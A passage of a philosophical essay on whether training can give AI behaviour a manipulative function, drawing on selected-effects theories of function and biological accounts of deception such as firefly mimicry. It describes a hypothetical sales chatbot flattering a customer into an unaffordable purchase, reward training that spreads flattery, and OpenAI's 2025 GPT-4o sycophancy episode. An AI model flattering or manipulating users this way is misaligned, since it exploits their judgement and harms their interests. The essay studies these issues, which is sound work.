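# Manipulation without intention: whether training can give AI behaviour a manipulative function

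## Why is it hard to say that an AI system manipulates people?

Manipulation influences a person's beliefs, feelings or choices through faulty means, such as trickery, pressure or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving good reasons. It falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Most writing on the subject is about human manipulators, and the stock example is Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will think his wife is unfaithful. People now also describe video feeds, advertising systems and chatbots as manipulative. The word is harder to apply to these systems because many definitions require a manipulator who intends to influence someone, and philosophers dispute whether an AI system can intend anything.

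Suppose someone who takes pictures on holiday asks an online shop's chatbot whether a $2,400 camera is worth the money. The chatbot replies that the question shows a photographer's eye, and that people with such an eye soon outgrow the cheaper models. Pleased, the customer buys a camera he cannot really afford and uses it twice. If a salesman had talked like this to close the sale, most people would readily call it manipulation. Flattery is on the usual lists of manipulative tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm first, and *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour by chatbots over long conversations, includes gaining trust through "excessive catering".

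If a company's engineers tell a chatbot to flatter customers, the chatbot is their tool, much as a misleading billboard would be. But a system may also seem to manipulate people when its engineers never intended it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an essay for general readers, describes an invented engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows all kinds of users videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns, because even people who are repelled by the videos keep watching. Something seems to have manipulated these viewers, but it is hard to say that the engineer did, since the engineer expected nothing like this.

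### The intention requirement

The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires a *mens rea*, the criminal law term for the state of mind that makes an act a crime. The manipulator intends to get another person to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent in how she does it. She need not think of this as manipulation. For example, a man meets Baron's condition if he wants a loan from his brother and does not much care whether he gets it through good reasons or guilt.

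Kate Manne loosens the requirement further. Her character Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously want them to. Manne still counts the gifts as manipulative, and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. But Joan does have a motive, even if it isn't conscious, and Manne tentatively keeps the requirement that a manipulator have one.

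In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson divide this view into a positive part, the intention or motive, and a negative part, the lack of concern. A chatbot without a mind trivially meets the negative part, since it can't be concerned about anything. The positive part is harder to meet. Counting unconscious motives as well as conscious aims helps the view account for Joan but not for the chatbot, since only something that wants things can have an unconscious motive. Whether machines have states of that sort is an old and unsettled question. Some current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a step such as "compliment the customer first" would look a good deal like an intention, but the camera customer would have been just as flattered without such a step.

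Requiring some kind of intention helps separate manipulation from accidents and explains why an accusation of manipulation usually carries blame. But the requirement has awkward results even for humans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, small children sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories demand, and some adults manipulate so habitually that it is unclear how much they intend it.

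Researchers also tend to drop the requirement of intention when they measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. The study ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model, while a comparison group read static information cards. The researchers counted the model's manipulative cues and recorded changes in what people believed and did. Neither measure tests whether the model acted deliberately. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both chat conditions, and in one they also told it to use manipulative cues, so the clearest intention in the experiments was their own. This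 doesn't undermine the finding that the model could shift beliefs and behaviour, but it suggests that the word "deliberately" played little part in how the study measured manipulation.

### Influence without a manipulator

One could define manipulation by the influence alone, without requiring intention. Anne Barnhill comes close to this. On her account, to manipulate someone is to influence her beliefs, desires or emotions directly, so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically do not serve her interests. For instance, a false belief falls short of the ideal for beliefs, as does an emotion that does not suit the situation of the ideal for emotions. Barnhill leaves open whether the influencer must also intend anything. Allen Wood goes further and says that manipulation can happen with no individual or group behind it. He defines it as influencing choices by circumventing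 or subverting a person's rational decision-making, and he counts the free market and the institution of advertising as manipulators, though neither has a state of mind.

Both definitions easily cover the camera case. The compliment produces more pride than a few holiday pictures warrant, and it draws the customer's attention away from how often he will use the camera. Pepp and colleagues also apply Barnhill's definition to Facebook's advertising algorithm, which may lead a user to want shoes she cannot afford, or to believe in a quick diet when experience should have taught her otherwise.

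Defining manipulation as defective influence includes too much. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who has avoided stepping on cracks in the pavement since learning a childhood rhyme about them. One day she mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it and an unwarranted fear, and her reaction comes from superstition rather than reason. Yet nobody would say, except figuratively, that the mud manipulated her. Adding further kinds of defective influence to the definition would not exclude the case, because one could even say that the mud deceives and pressures her.

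Requiring the influencer to be a person does not help either. Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who resembles his former partner, and he starts to long for the old drunken excitement and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires and emotions much as a skilled manipulator might, but has not manipulated him.

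A defender of Wood could accept both results and say that the mud and the stranger do manipulate. Pepp and colleagues rightly reject this reply, because a concept that covers every chance event that makes someone less rational doesn't help identify what worries people about chatbots. They propose a further condition on why the influencing behaviour occurs.

Michael Klenk proposes another middle position, in which manipulation is a form of carelessness: the manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this could make an algorithm a manipulator if it operates without any such concern. But mud has no concern for Jane's reasons either, and it does not manipulate her. Klenk's definition avoids this objection only because it refers to what the manipulator *wishes* the target to do, which brings back the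 positive part of Baron's requirement. One could blame the designers' carelessness instead. That seems sensible as a rule about responsibility, but it leaves open what the designers should have taken care to prevent.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) offers a more behavioural test, under which a manipulative system acts *as if* it were deliberately and secretly following an incentive to change a person. This excludes the mud, which does not act as if it were pursuing anything. Requiring secrecy seems too strict, since a teenager who nags for a phone can be manipulative without hiding anything. The "as if" test also describes how behaviour looks from outside. Two chatbots could give the same compliment, one because compliments had sold cameras and the other by a fluke of wording, and we could not tell which was which from a single reply.

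### Manipulation and deception

Deception is narrower than manipulation and is one common means of it. It means causing false or less accurate beliefs other than by accident or mistake. The literature has not settled the boundary between the two terms, and Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who mean different things by them risk arguing past each other. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, so their definition again depends on the disputed notion of intention.

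Manipulation does not require falsehood. Guilt trips, sulking and peer pressure often work openly. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) includes a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, famous for shaping the behaviour of animals with rewards. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and without telling him anything untrue, they soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

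In the camera case, the chatbot could influence the customer with or without misinforming him. If it says that the camera is waterproof when it is not, it gives him a false belief about the product. If it reopens the conversation every evening to ask whether he is still hesitating, it wears him down without misinforming him. The compliment falls in between, because it may leave him with an inflated idea of his talent even if every statement about the camera is accurate. A check of the chatbot's product claims would catch only the false claim about waterproofing.

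### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A chatbot may learn to compliment users during training, even if nobody told it to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report* how developers build such systems in stages. A language model is a very large network of simple processing units. The connections between these units have numerical strengths, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Each time it predicts badly, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that it would have done better. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing, including sales patter. The model could therefore produce some flattery just by imitating text. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions training on human data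 when it discusses how systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. The model first trains on examples of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several responses to a prompt and each response gets a score, called the reward. The reward may reflect correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and other things. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model's policy is its probability of giving each possible response to a given input, so reinforcement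 learning changes the policy to increase the reward.

Small training updates can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a shopper's question with a compliment one time in ten, and that people rate those answers a little higher. If each update raises the odds of a compliment by 5 per cent, the model will give compliments in more than half of its answers after fifty updates and in about 94 per cent after a hundred. This can happen without the raters noticing that they are rewarding flattery, as long as they like it.

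Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found that it had become markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and the company's early assessment was that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Because the update combined several changes, it is uncertain how much this one contributed. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so if the company's intentions played any part, they were to prevent this behaviour.

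Reward shaped the model much as the students' attention shaped Skinner, except that the students had a plan. When a compliment spreads through a chatbot's answers because customers respond to it, it spreads because of its effect on people. The mud on Jane's pavement, by contrast, looks like a crack for reasons unrelated to how cracks affect her. The compliment also differs from Iago's handkerchief, because nobody need have meant it to work. It can still have a function, which is what a behaviour is for, whether or not anyone had that in mind. Function lies between an intention to influence people and a mere effect on them. Training may give an AI system's behaviour such a function, and the function may be manipulative.

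## What is a function if nobody designed the thing?

A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody made it to do that. Nobody made the heart, yet biologists say its function is to pump blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise, which can help a doctor notice a faulty valve, but making noise is not its function. A theory of function has to explain this difference without appealing to a designer. It also has to explain how a heart that has stopped pumping can still have the function of pumping, since otherwise no organ could malfunction.

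### Wright's formula and its repair

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that applies to both designed objects, such as corkscrews, and organs, such as hearts. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. A corkscrew is in the drawer because it pulls corks. Animals have hearts because hearts pump; hearts also thump, but that isn't why animals have them. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credited Wright's article with decisively reorienting the debate, and much of the later work refined his idea.

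The word "because" creates a difficulty, since a heart cannot pump until it exists, and so its pumping seems to come too late to explain its existence. Robert Cummins made this objection in 1975. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes him calling what the heart does "causally irrelevant" to its presence. The formula also counts some effects as functions when they are not, as Christopher Boorse showed with an imaginary laboratory accident. A hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

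In the early 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander independently remedied this by looking for the useful effect in the past. An animal's heart exists because its ancestors' hearts pumped, and animals with such hearts left more offspring than their rivals did, so no effect has to come before its cause. On this selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through a past process of selection, why the trait exists or persists. The theory also excludes the leaking hose, because the leak persisted by disabling the one person who would have mended it, not by winning out over other leaks.

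Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, traces the basic idea back to Goblot, a forgotten French philosopher. Goblot argued in 1900 that flowers have nectar glands because the glands attract insects, and that natural selection makes this true without any intelligence.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition of "proper function". In the basic case, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. A thing can also derive its function from whatever produced it. For example, a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, so the pattern is not a copy of an earlier one. But the mechanism that arranges the pigment has the function of hiding the animal, and it does so by making patterns, so the new pattern has that function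 too. Millikan applies her definition to learned behaviours, customs, words and tools as well as to organs.

Because function depends on history, a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped. A thing doesn't even have to succeed most of the time to have a function. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate but is still a mating display. If flattery has a function, it keeps that function even when it has no effect on the customer.

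The theory might seem unable to explain how William Harvey worked out the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin, since he cannot have had natural selection in mind. Millikan replies that her definition is meant to work like the statement that water is H2O, which doesn't describe what people have in mind. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander's 1991 paper, instead defends the analysis of concepts, but the concept it analyses is that of modern biologists, so what Harvey meant does not matter. Both answers meet the objection, but Millikan's is easier to apply outside biology. On her view, the question is whether the process that gave hearts their function also occurs with chatbots, whether or not engineers use the word "function" about them.

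### Selection for and selection of

Hearts that pumped well were also red and noisy, and animals passed on the colour and the noise along with the pumping. Knowing which traits survived is therefore not enough to identify a function.

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the difference between selection *of* and selection *for*. The toy is a closed container with several floors, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and when the child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so every ball at the bottom is green. Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* small size only, because size is what got them through.

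We can check this by imagining cases where the two properties are separated. A small red ball would fall to the bottom, and a large green one would stay at the top. Likewise, a pale, silent heart would have kept an animal alive if it pumped, and a red, noisy heart that didn't pump would have been useless. David Buller uses this distinction in a standard statement of the theory: a trait has the function of producing an effect if there was selection for the trait because it had produced that effect.

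Suppose training makes a chatbot's answers both longer and more flattering. The extra length may have no function. Perhaps the people who rated the answers liked the compliments, and the compliments made the answers longer. To find out, we would have to know how they rated long answers without compliments and short answers with them.

### Functions without reproduction

Hearts belong to animals that reproduce, but synapses (the connections between brain cells) do not reproduce, and it is at least odd to say that habits do. Justin Garson therefore proposes a generalized selected-effects theory, in which a trait's function is whatever it did that led it either to reproduce more than its rivals or to outlast them. He calls the second process differential retention, where some variants persist better than others in the same population without reproducing.

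The developing brain forms many more synapses than it keeps. Those that fire in step with others tend to last, and the rest disappear. On Garson's theory, a surviving synapse has the function of doing whatever made it outlast its competitors. Learning by trial and error can create functions in the same way. If an infant's piercing cries bring its father more often than its other cries do, the infant comes to cry piercingly. The piercing cry then has the function of attracting the father, whether or not the infant understands this.

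Garson's main argument is that requiring copying is arbitrary. The traditional theory is attractive because it explains why a trait is there and how it can malfunction, but a history of retention explains both just as well.

Critics reply that stones would then have functions. Soft stones on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a stone's hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a crumbling stone is malfunctioning. Garson at first answered that the stones are not a population, because one stone's wear doesn't affect the others. Peter Schulte then pointed to rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and so do affect each other's chances of lasting.

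Garson has since tightened his definition. The members of a population must be of the same type, and they must affect each other's prospects by using a shared resource, so that one member's use helps or hinders another's. Two hungry mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition. The falling rocks don't, because hard rocks don't take anything that soft rocks need. The resource that two possible cries share is less obvious. It may be the infant's breath, since giving one cry uses an occasion when the infant could have given the other. Whether a chatbot's possible answers compete in a similar way depends on how training works.

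Other philosophers prefer to keep the copying requirement. Brandon Conley argues that Millikan's derived functions already cover synapses, because the mechanism that prunes them has an evolved function and the synapses it keeps derive their functions from it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, also responds to the objection that the traditional theory cannot assign functions to traits that first appear during an animal's lifetime. But requiring copying doesn't exclude every odd case. Garson borrows an example from Kenneth Schaffner of a machine that clones any ball bearing that falls into a certain gap. Smooth bearings happen to fall in more often, so smoothness spreads by copying even though it has no function.

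Garson's version also allows learning to produce functions that conflict with evolved ones. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex, but a person can learn to pursue cocaine at the expense of both. Garson accepts that the system may then have two opposed functions. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against his theory. He replies that the traditional theory permits them too, since selection among individuals can favour a trait, such as aggression, that selection among groups opposes. His reply seems right, so a learned behaviour can have a function that runs against the purpose of the system that learned it.

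### Which effect is the function?

A trait usually has a chain of effects. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which brings nutrients to the cells, which keeps the animal alive. All of these effects helped hearts to spread. Many philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, are willing to call any of them the heart's function, depending on what they want to explain.

In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson count only a trait's most proximal effect as its function, meaning the effect it produces directly and not by doing something else. On this rule, the heart's function is to pump. Circulating the blood is the function of the whole circulatory system, which includes the arteries and veins.

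They argue that the parts of an animal are meant to do different things. If distant effects were functions, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the function of keeping the animal alive, and naming an organ's function would no longer identify what that organ contributes. They add that when a car won't start, every part of the engine is failing to make the car go, but it would be foolish to replace the crankshaft if the fault is in a timer. Similarly, in medicine, a clot in an artery can stop blood flowing although nothing is wrong with the heart.

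Neander had already discussed the similar case of a woman who cannot conceive because her fallopian tubes are blocked. Biologists don't say that her ovaries are malfunctioning. Neander concluded that all the effects in the chain count equally as functions, but that only the most specific one decides whether a part is malfunctioning. The cases of the engine and the clot fit her view as well as they fit the stricter rule. They show which description a mechanic or doctor needs, but they don't show that the other descriptions are false unless we also assume that functions are always distinctive. On either view, one should start with a part's most immediate effect to find out what it is supposed to do.

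Which effect we count as the function matters for flattery. In the camera case, the compliment pleases the customer, which makes him less careful. He then buys the camera, and the sale may raise a score the company uses to judge its chatbot. If the function were the last effect in this chain, the compliment would have the same function as everything else that persisted because it raised the score, including honest advice. Under the proximal rule, the function is the compliment's effect on the customer's feelings or judgement, which is what we have to examine to decide whether the influence is manipulative.

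### Causal-role functions

Cummins drew a different lesson from the puzzle about "because". He complained that philosophers had assumed, without properly defending it, that we name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. On his account, a function is a part's contribution to some ability of a larger system. To explain how an animal supplies its muscles with oxygen, a physiologist divides the task into simpler ones, and pumping is the heart's share, whatever the heart's history. Millikan accepts that an exact double of an animal, formed by chance, would have no proper functions, but the double's heart would have the same causal role as the original's.

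This is a good account of much scientific work, including finding out how a machine operates. But it does not settle which effects are functions and which are side effects. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, give the example of neurons, which transmit signals and also produce heat. Both are causal roles, but only transmitting signals seems to be what neurons are for. Similarly, clouds contribute to the water cycle by making rain, but as Millikan observes, clouds have no purpose.

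The account also doesn't supply a norm for what a part should do. According to Cummins, something that functions as a pump must be able to pump. A heart that cannot pump has therefore lost its function, and it is hard to say that it is failing at anything. Conley has since tried to solve this problem by comparing a broken part with similar parts in similar systems, so that a failing heart still has the role that hearts in general play. This may explain malfunction without appealing to a part's history, but it doesn't make the clouds' role a purpose.

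Garson, following Neander, holds that scientists use the word "function" in both senses, so we don't have to choose one for every purpose. But causal roles are too common to distinguish manipulation from accidental influence. The streak of mud that Jane took for a crack in the pavement plays a causal role in her stepping aside, just as the compliment plays one in the sale of the camera. The mud, however, has no history in which its effect on people like Jane helped to keep it there.

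### Does selection presuppose functions?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, raise four objections to selected-effects theories. Two target "bare" versions, which require only that a trait produced an effect and that parents passed the trait on. Such versions would count the heart's redness as functional and would not distinguish healthy wisdom teeth from impacted ones. A defender can answer the first example with Sober's distinction, since there was never selection for redness. The second example can be treated as malfunction, because if wisdom teeth are for chewing, an impacted one has that function but fails to perform it.

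García-Valdecasas and Deacon also mention the wings of ostriches, which descend from wings used for flight. Counting only recent selection, as Godfrey-Smith and Garson do, helps with this case. If balance and display explain why ostriches have kept their wings in their recent evolution, then the wings are for balance and display.

Their other two objections apply to every version of the theory. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. It can keep only hearts that already pump, and the energy for pumping comes from the animal. Explaining function by selection therefore takes for granted that hearts function and doesn't explain how they come to do so. The theory also seems to lead to a regress, because each heart owes its function to earlier hearts, which owed theirs to hearts before them. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would define function by the work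 an organism does at each moment to maintain itself against decay.

A defender of the theory can agree that selection plays no part in pumping blood, because the theory is meant to explain why animals have hearts and what counts as a heart's failure, leaving physiology to explain how hearts pump. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal power, but argues that they are still useful to physiologists in explaining how complex bodies work.

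The regress ends if we distinguish a useful effect from a function. The first organ that pumped was useful to its owner, but it was not yet *for* pumping. Its descendants were for pumping because they existed thanks to that usefulness. Goblot made much the same point in 1900 when he said that a new trait may serve an end before it is made for that end. The history of a function can therefore begin with a useful effect that is not yet a function, so no earlier round of selection is necessary.

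This reply has a drawback. Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest an unfamiliar sugar. The mutation helps at once, but on the selected-effects theory it has no function until selection has acted on it. They find this counterintuitive and prefer to define functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. A defender of the selected-effects theory has to say that the new ability is useful and has a causal role, but acquires its proper function later.

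The delay seems to give the right result for flattery. A chatbot's first compliment to a customer may be a fluke of imitation, even if it sells a camera. It makes sense to say what compliments are for only once they persist because earlier ones pleased people. Accounts based on survival or self-maintenance fit this case less well, since a chatbot has no metabolism to keep going and need not gain anything from the sale. As the cocaine habit shows, a learned behaviour can persist because of its effects without benefiting the learner.

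## How do biologists describe manipulation by animals that have no intentions?

In 1978 the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals are a means of manipulation. Biologists had mostly thought of signalling as sharing information for everybody's benefit. But natural selection favours a signal only if sending it helps to spread the sender's genes, so Dawkins and Krebs expected signals to resemble advertising more than conversation, and to get other animals to do what suits the signaller. In their account, a signal can manipulate without the animal intending it, because selection has shaped the signal to influence other animals' behaviour.

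Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, added an account of the animal that receives the signal. Animals benefit from predicting what others are about to do, which they called mind-reading, although it requires no concept of a mind. Suppose a dog draws back its lips before it bites, only because this keeps them out of the way. Other dogs that notice this can retreat in time. But once they retreat at the sight of bared teeth, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without biting. Their habit of predicting gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

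At first the drawn-back lips are only a cue. A cue is informative but did not evolve to be, like the lengthening days that prompt some plants to flower. John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receivers' response has also evolved. Under the selected-effects theory, a signal therefore has the function of influencing its receivers.

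Krebs and Dawkins predicted that when the interests of signallers and receivers conflict, receivers would evolve to be sceptical and signallers would respond with signals that take ever more effort. They expected low-effort "conspiratorial whispers" to be enough when the two sides' interests agree. In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble built a general model that covers both situations.

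According to theories of honest signalling, however, manipulation can't last. If responding to a signal usually harms the animals that respond, those that ignore it will leave more offspring, and eventually no animals will respond. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, written for a textbook on animal communication, says that a signal persists only if senders and receivers both benefit from the information it provides. This seems right on average, but senders could still sometimes use a signal dishonestly if receivers generally benefit from heeding it. Wiley argues in *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?* that honesty and deception can both be stable when communication is noisy.

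### The firefly's flash

The usual example of such dishonest use is a firefly. In most firefly species, a flying male flashes in a pattern specific to his species, and a female in the grass answers with her own flash. Females of the genus *Photuris* also answer males of another genus, *Photinus*, by imitating the reply of a *Photinus* female, and they eat the males that come. Biologists do not suppose that a *Photuris* female thinks about what the male believes.

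*Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) describes fieldwork by the entomologist James Lloyd, who followed 199 *Photinus* males for a total of 10.9 miles. The males gave 7,988 flash patterns. Only two females of their own species answered, compared with eleven *Photuris* females.

A male that ignored every answer would be safe from this predator but would have no offspring. *Photuris* females catch only about 10 to 15 per cent of the males they try to catch. On these figures, if males had approached all thirteen females, we would expect two matings and between one and two deaths. The numbers are too small to rely on, but they show how responding could benefit males on average.

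Selection has made the males more careful, though. *Photinus macdermotti* males usually land a few centimetres from the answering light and walk the rest of the way. *Photuris* females move down the stem to a more hidden place as a male approaches, then answer rarely and dimly, which seems to make the imitation harder to detect. *Photuris versicolor* can imitate the females of four other species.

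### Measuring misinformation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts probabilities. If q is a possible state of the world and m is a message, the information that m carries about q is

I(m,q) = log2(P(q|m) / P(q))

Here P(q) is the probability of q before the message, and P(q|m) is its probability afterwards. The logarithm counts doublings, in units called bits, so a message carries one bit about q if it doubles the probability of q and none if it leaves the probability unchanged. The probabilities depend on how often signals and states occur together, so the measure applies even to a receiver that has no beliefs.

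Suppose, with invented numbers, that a *Photinus* male is flying towards a patch of grass. There is a 2 per cent chance that it contains a willing female of his species, a 1 per cent chance that it contains a hungry *Photuris* female, and a 97 per cent chance that it contains neither. Both females always give the mating flash, and nothing else does. The flash therefore rules out the third possibility and leaves the other two in the same ratio, so the probability of a mate rises to two thirds and the probability of a predator rises to one third. Each is about 33 times higher than before, which means the flash carries about 5.06 bits of information about each.

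For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state. A predator's flash meets this test because it raises the probability of a mate 33-fold when no mate is there. By this measure, a real mate's honest flash misinforms the male just as much, because it raises the probability of a predator 33-fold when no predator is there.

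Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give a simpler example of the same problem. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so the chance that the ball is under each of the others rises from a third to a half. One of those two cups is empty, and the probability that it hides the ball has gone up, yet the player has learned something and nobody has misled him. Misinformation in Skyrms's sense is therefore much too common to be deception by itself, and Skyrms adds further conditions.

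### Telling deception from error

A definition of deception should also exclude honest mistakes. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see predators. If a monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and calls, the others flee needlessly, but the monkey has not deceived them. In people, we usually distinguish deception from error by the speaker's intention. Biologists need a criterion that doesn't depend on intention.

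Most biologists describe such manipulation in terms of its benefit to the signaller. For William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki (2005), the receiver's response must benefit the signaller, and it must be one that would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition held, when in fact the condition does not hold. Skyrms requires that the signaller send misinformation systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. The *Photuris* female satisfies both definitions. A male's approach would be appropriate if her flash came from a mate, but it comes from a predator that eats him.

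The monkey that called by mistake normally gains nothing. But the others might drop a banana as they flee, and the caller might pick it up. A single lucky gain doesn't make the mistake deception, so the benefit has to be systematic. Fallis and Lewis explain that a benefit is required to show that the misleading signal is no accident, because something, such as selection, keeps animals sending it.

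However, a benefit doesn't guarantee this. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which a sender sometimes gives a misleading signal and gets a payoff of 4. The sender would have got nothing if the receiver had known the truth, so it benefits by Skyrms's standard. But in the same situation the sender sometimes gives an uninformative signal instead and gets 12, and the sender's average payoff is 4.5. In the usual models of evolution, signals with below-average payoffs become rarer. The misleading signal should therefore be dying out, and its benefit doesn't explain why senders use it. Fallis and Lewis conclude that Skyrms has defined benefit in the wrong way. One could also conclude that benefit is only a rough sign of a certain kind of history, and that a definition should mention that history directly.

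*Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) uses the idea of strategic exploitation to define deception without reference to intentions. To be deceptive in a given situation, a signal must produce a response that exists because it benefits receivers in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. Sending the signal must also be part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that animals can inherit or learn. Selection must have maintained this strategy at least partly because of the response it produces in the given situation.

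*Photinus* males fly towards the flash because doing so has led to mating. *Photuris* females go on flashing because males come. When a real *Photinus* female flashes, the male's response benefits him in that situation, so she does not exploit him. The honest false alarm satisfies the first half of Birch's definition, since monkeys flee because fleeing has saved them from predators, and no predator is present. But it does not satisfy the second half, because selection has not maintained mistaken calling for its effect on other monkeys.

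### The functional definition

In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) use the selected-effects theory to define something as deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another animal and does cause one. The *Photuris* flash exists because earlier flashes made males register a mate that was not there. The monkey's alarm call exists because earlier calls came often enough when there was a predator. A mistaken call misinforms the other monkeys, but it isn't deceptive because alarm calls don't have the function of misinforming.

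On this account, deception need not involve a signal. The common sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, deceives predators by looking like seaweed, but a predator that passes it by is not giving an evolved response to a signal. The account also covers people, as when Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky. His denial had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. Artiga and Paternotte thus treat intention and natural selection as two ways in which a thing can come to have a misleading function. If they are right, definitions of deception that require an intention are too narrow.

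The same signal can have different functions in different circumstances, so identifying its function requires looking at how it is used as well as how it sounds. Capuchins sometimes give predator alarms near food when there is no predator. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms. Nearly all the monkeys that gave false alarms were subordinates trying to get food from a more dominant monkey. The dominant monkeys fled about 40 per cent of the time, and when they did, the caller's feeding success increased in about 70 per cent of cases. The call's general function is to warn others. But if subordinates keep calling near a rival's banana because it clears the platform, the call's function in those circumstances is to mislead the rival.

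Artiga and Paternotte argue that a trait can have a function without being permanent or universal, because recent selection is enough to give it one. They are answering the objection that deceptive traits may change too quickly to acquire functions, since the victims keep evolving better defences. Only some male scorpion flies imitate females to get the insects that other males offer during courtship, but biologists don't doubt that this is an adaptation.

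Birch mainly objects that Artiga and Paternotte don't specify what "misinformative" means. If it has Skyrms's meaning, their definition of deception is too broad. Suppose a species has a single alarm call for two predators, and the same escape works against both. Whichever predator is present, the call also raises the probability of the absent one. If the call also has the function of putting its receivers into this misinformed state, it counts as deceptive, although the caller is warning them as well as it can.

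Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, accept the objection and replace the misinformative state with a false representation. On their account, a deceptive trait partly copies something else, the model, and its function is to use this resemblance to give the receiver the same representation the model would, but a false one. The *Photuris* flash partly copies the flash of a *Photinus* female, and its function is to make the male represent a *Photinus* female where there is none. The mistaken alarm call again has no such function.

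This revision also distinguishes deception from other mimicry. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant and look alike, so a bird that has tried one avoids both. The bird can't tell the two apart, but the resemblance isn't deceptive, because its function is not to make the bird represent anything falsely. Deceptive mimicry also doesn't have to copy something that exists. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake, just as a lie can be a sentence that nobody has spoken before.

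This definition applies only to receivers that can represent the world, at least minimally. Artiga and Paternotte accept that whether bacteria can deceive one another depends on whether they have such representations. Birch's definition avoids this question because it refers only to probabilities and behaviour. The requirement causes no difficulty for human victims, since people plainly represent the world.

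### Does the deceiver have to gain and the victim lose?

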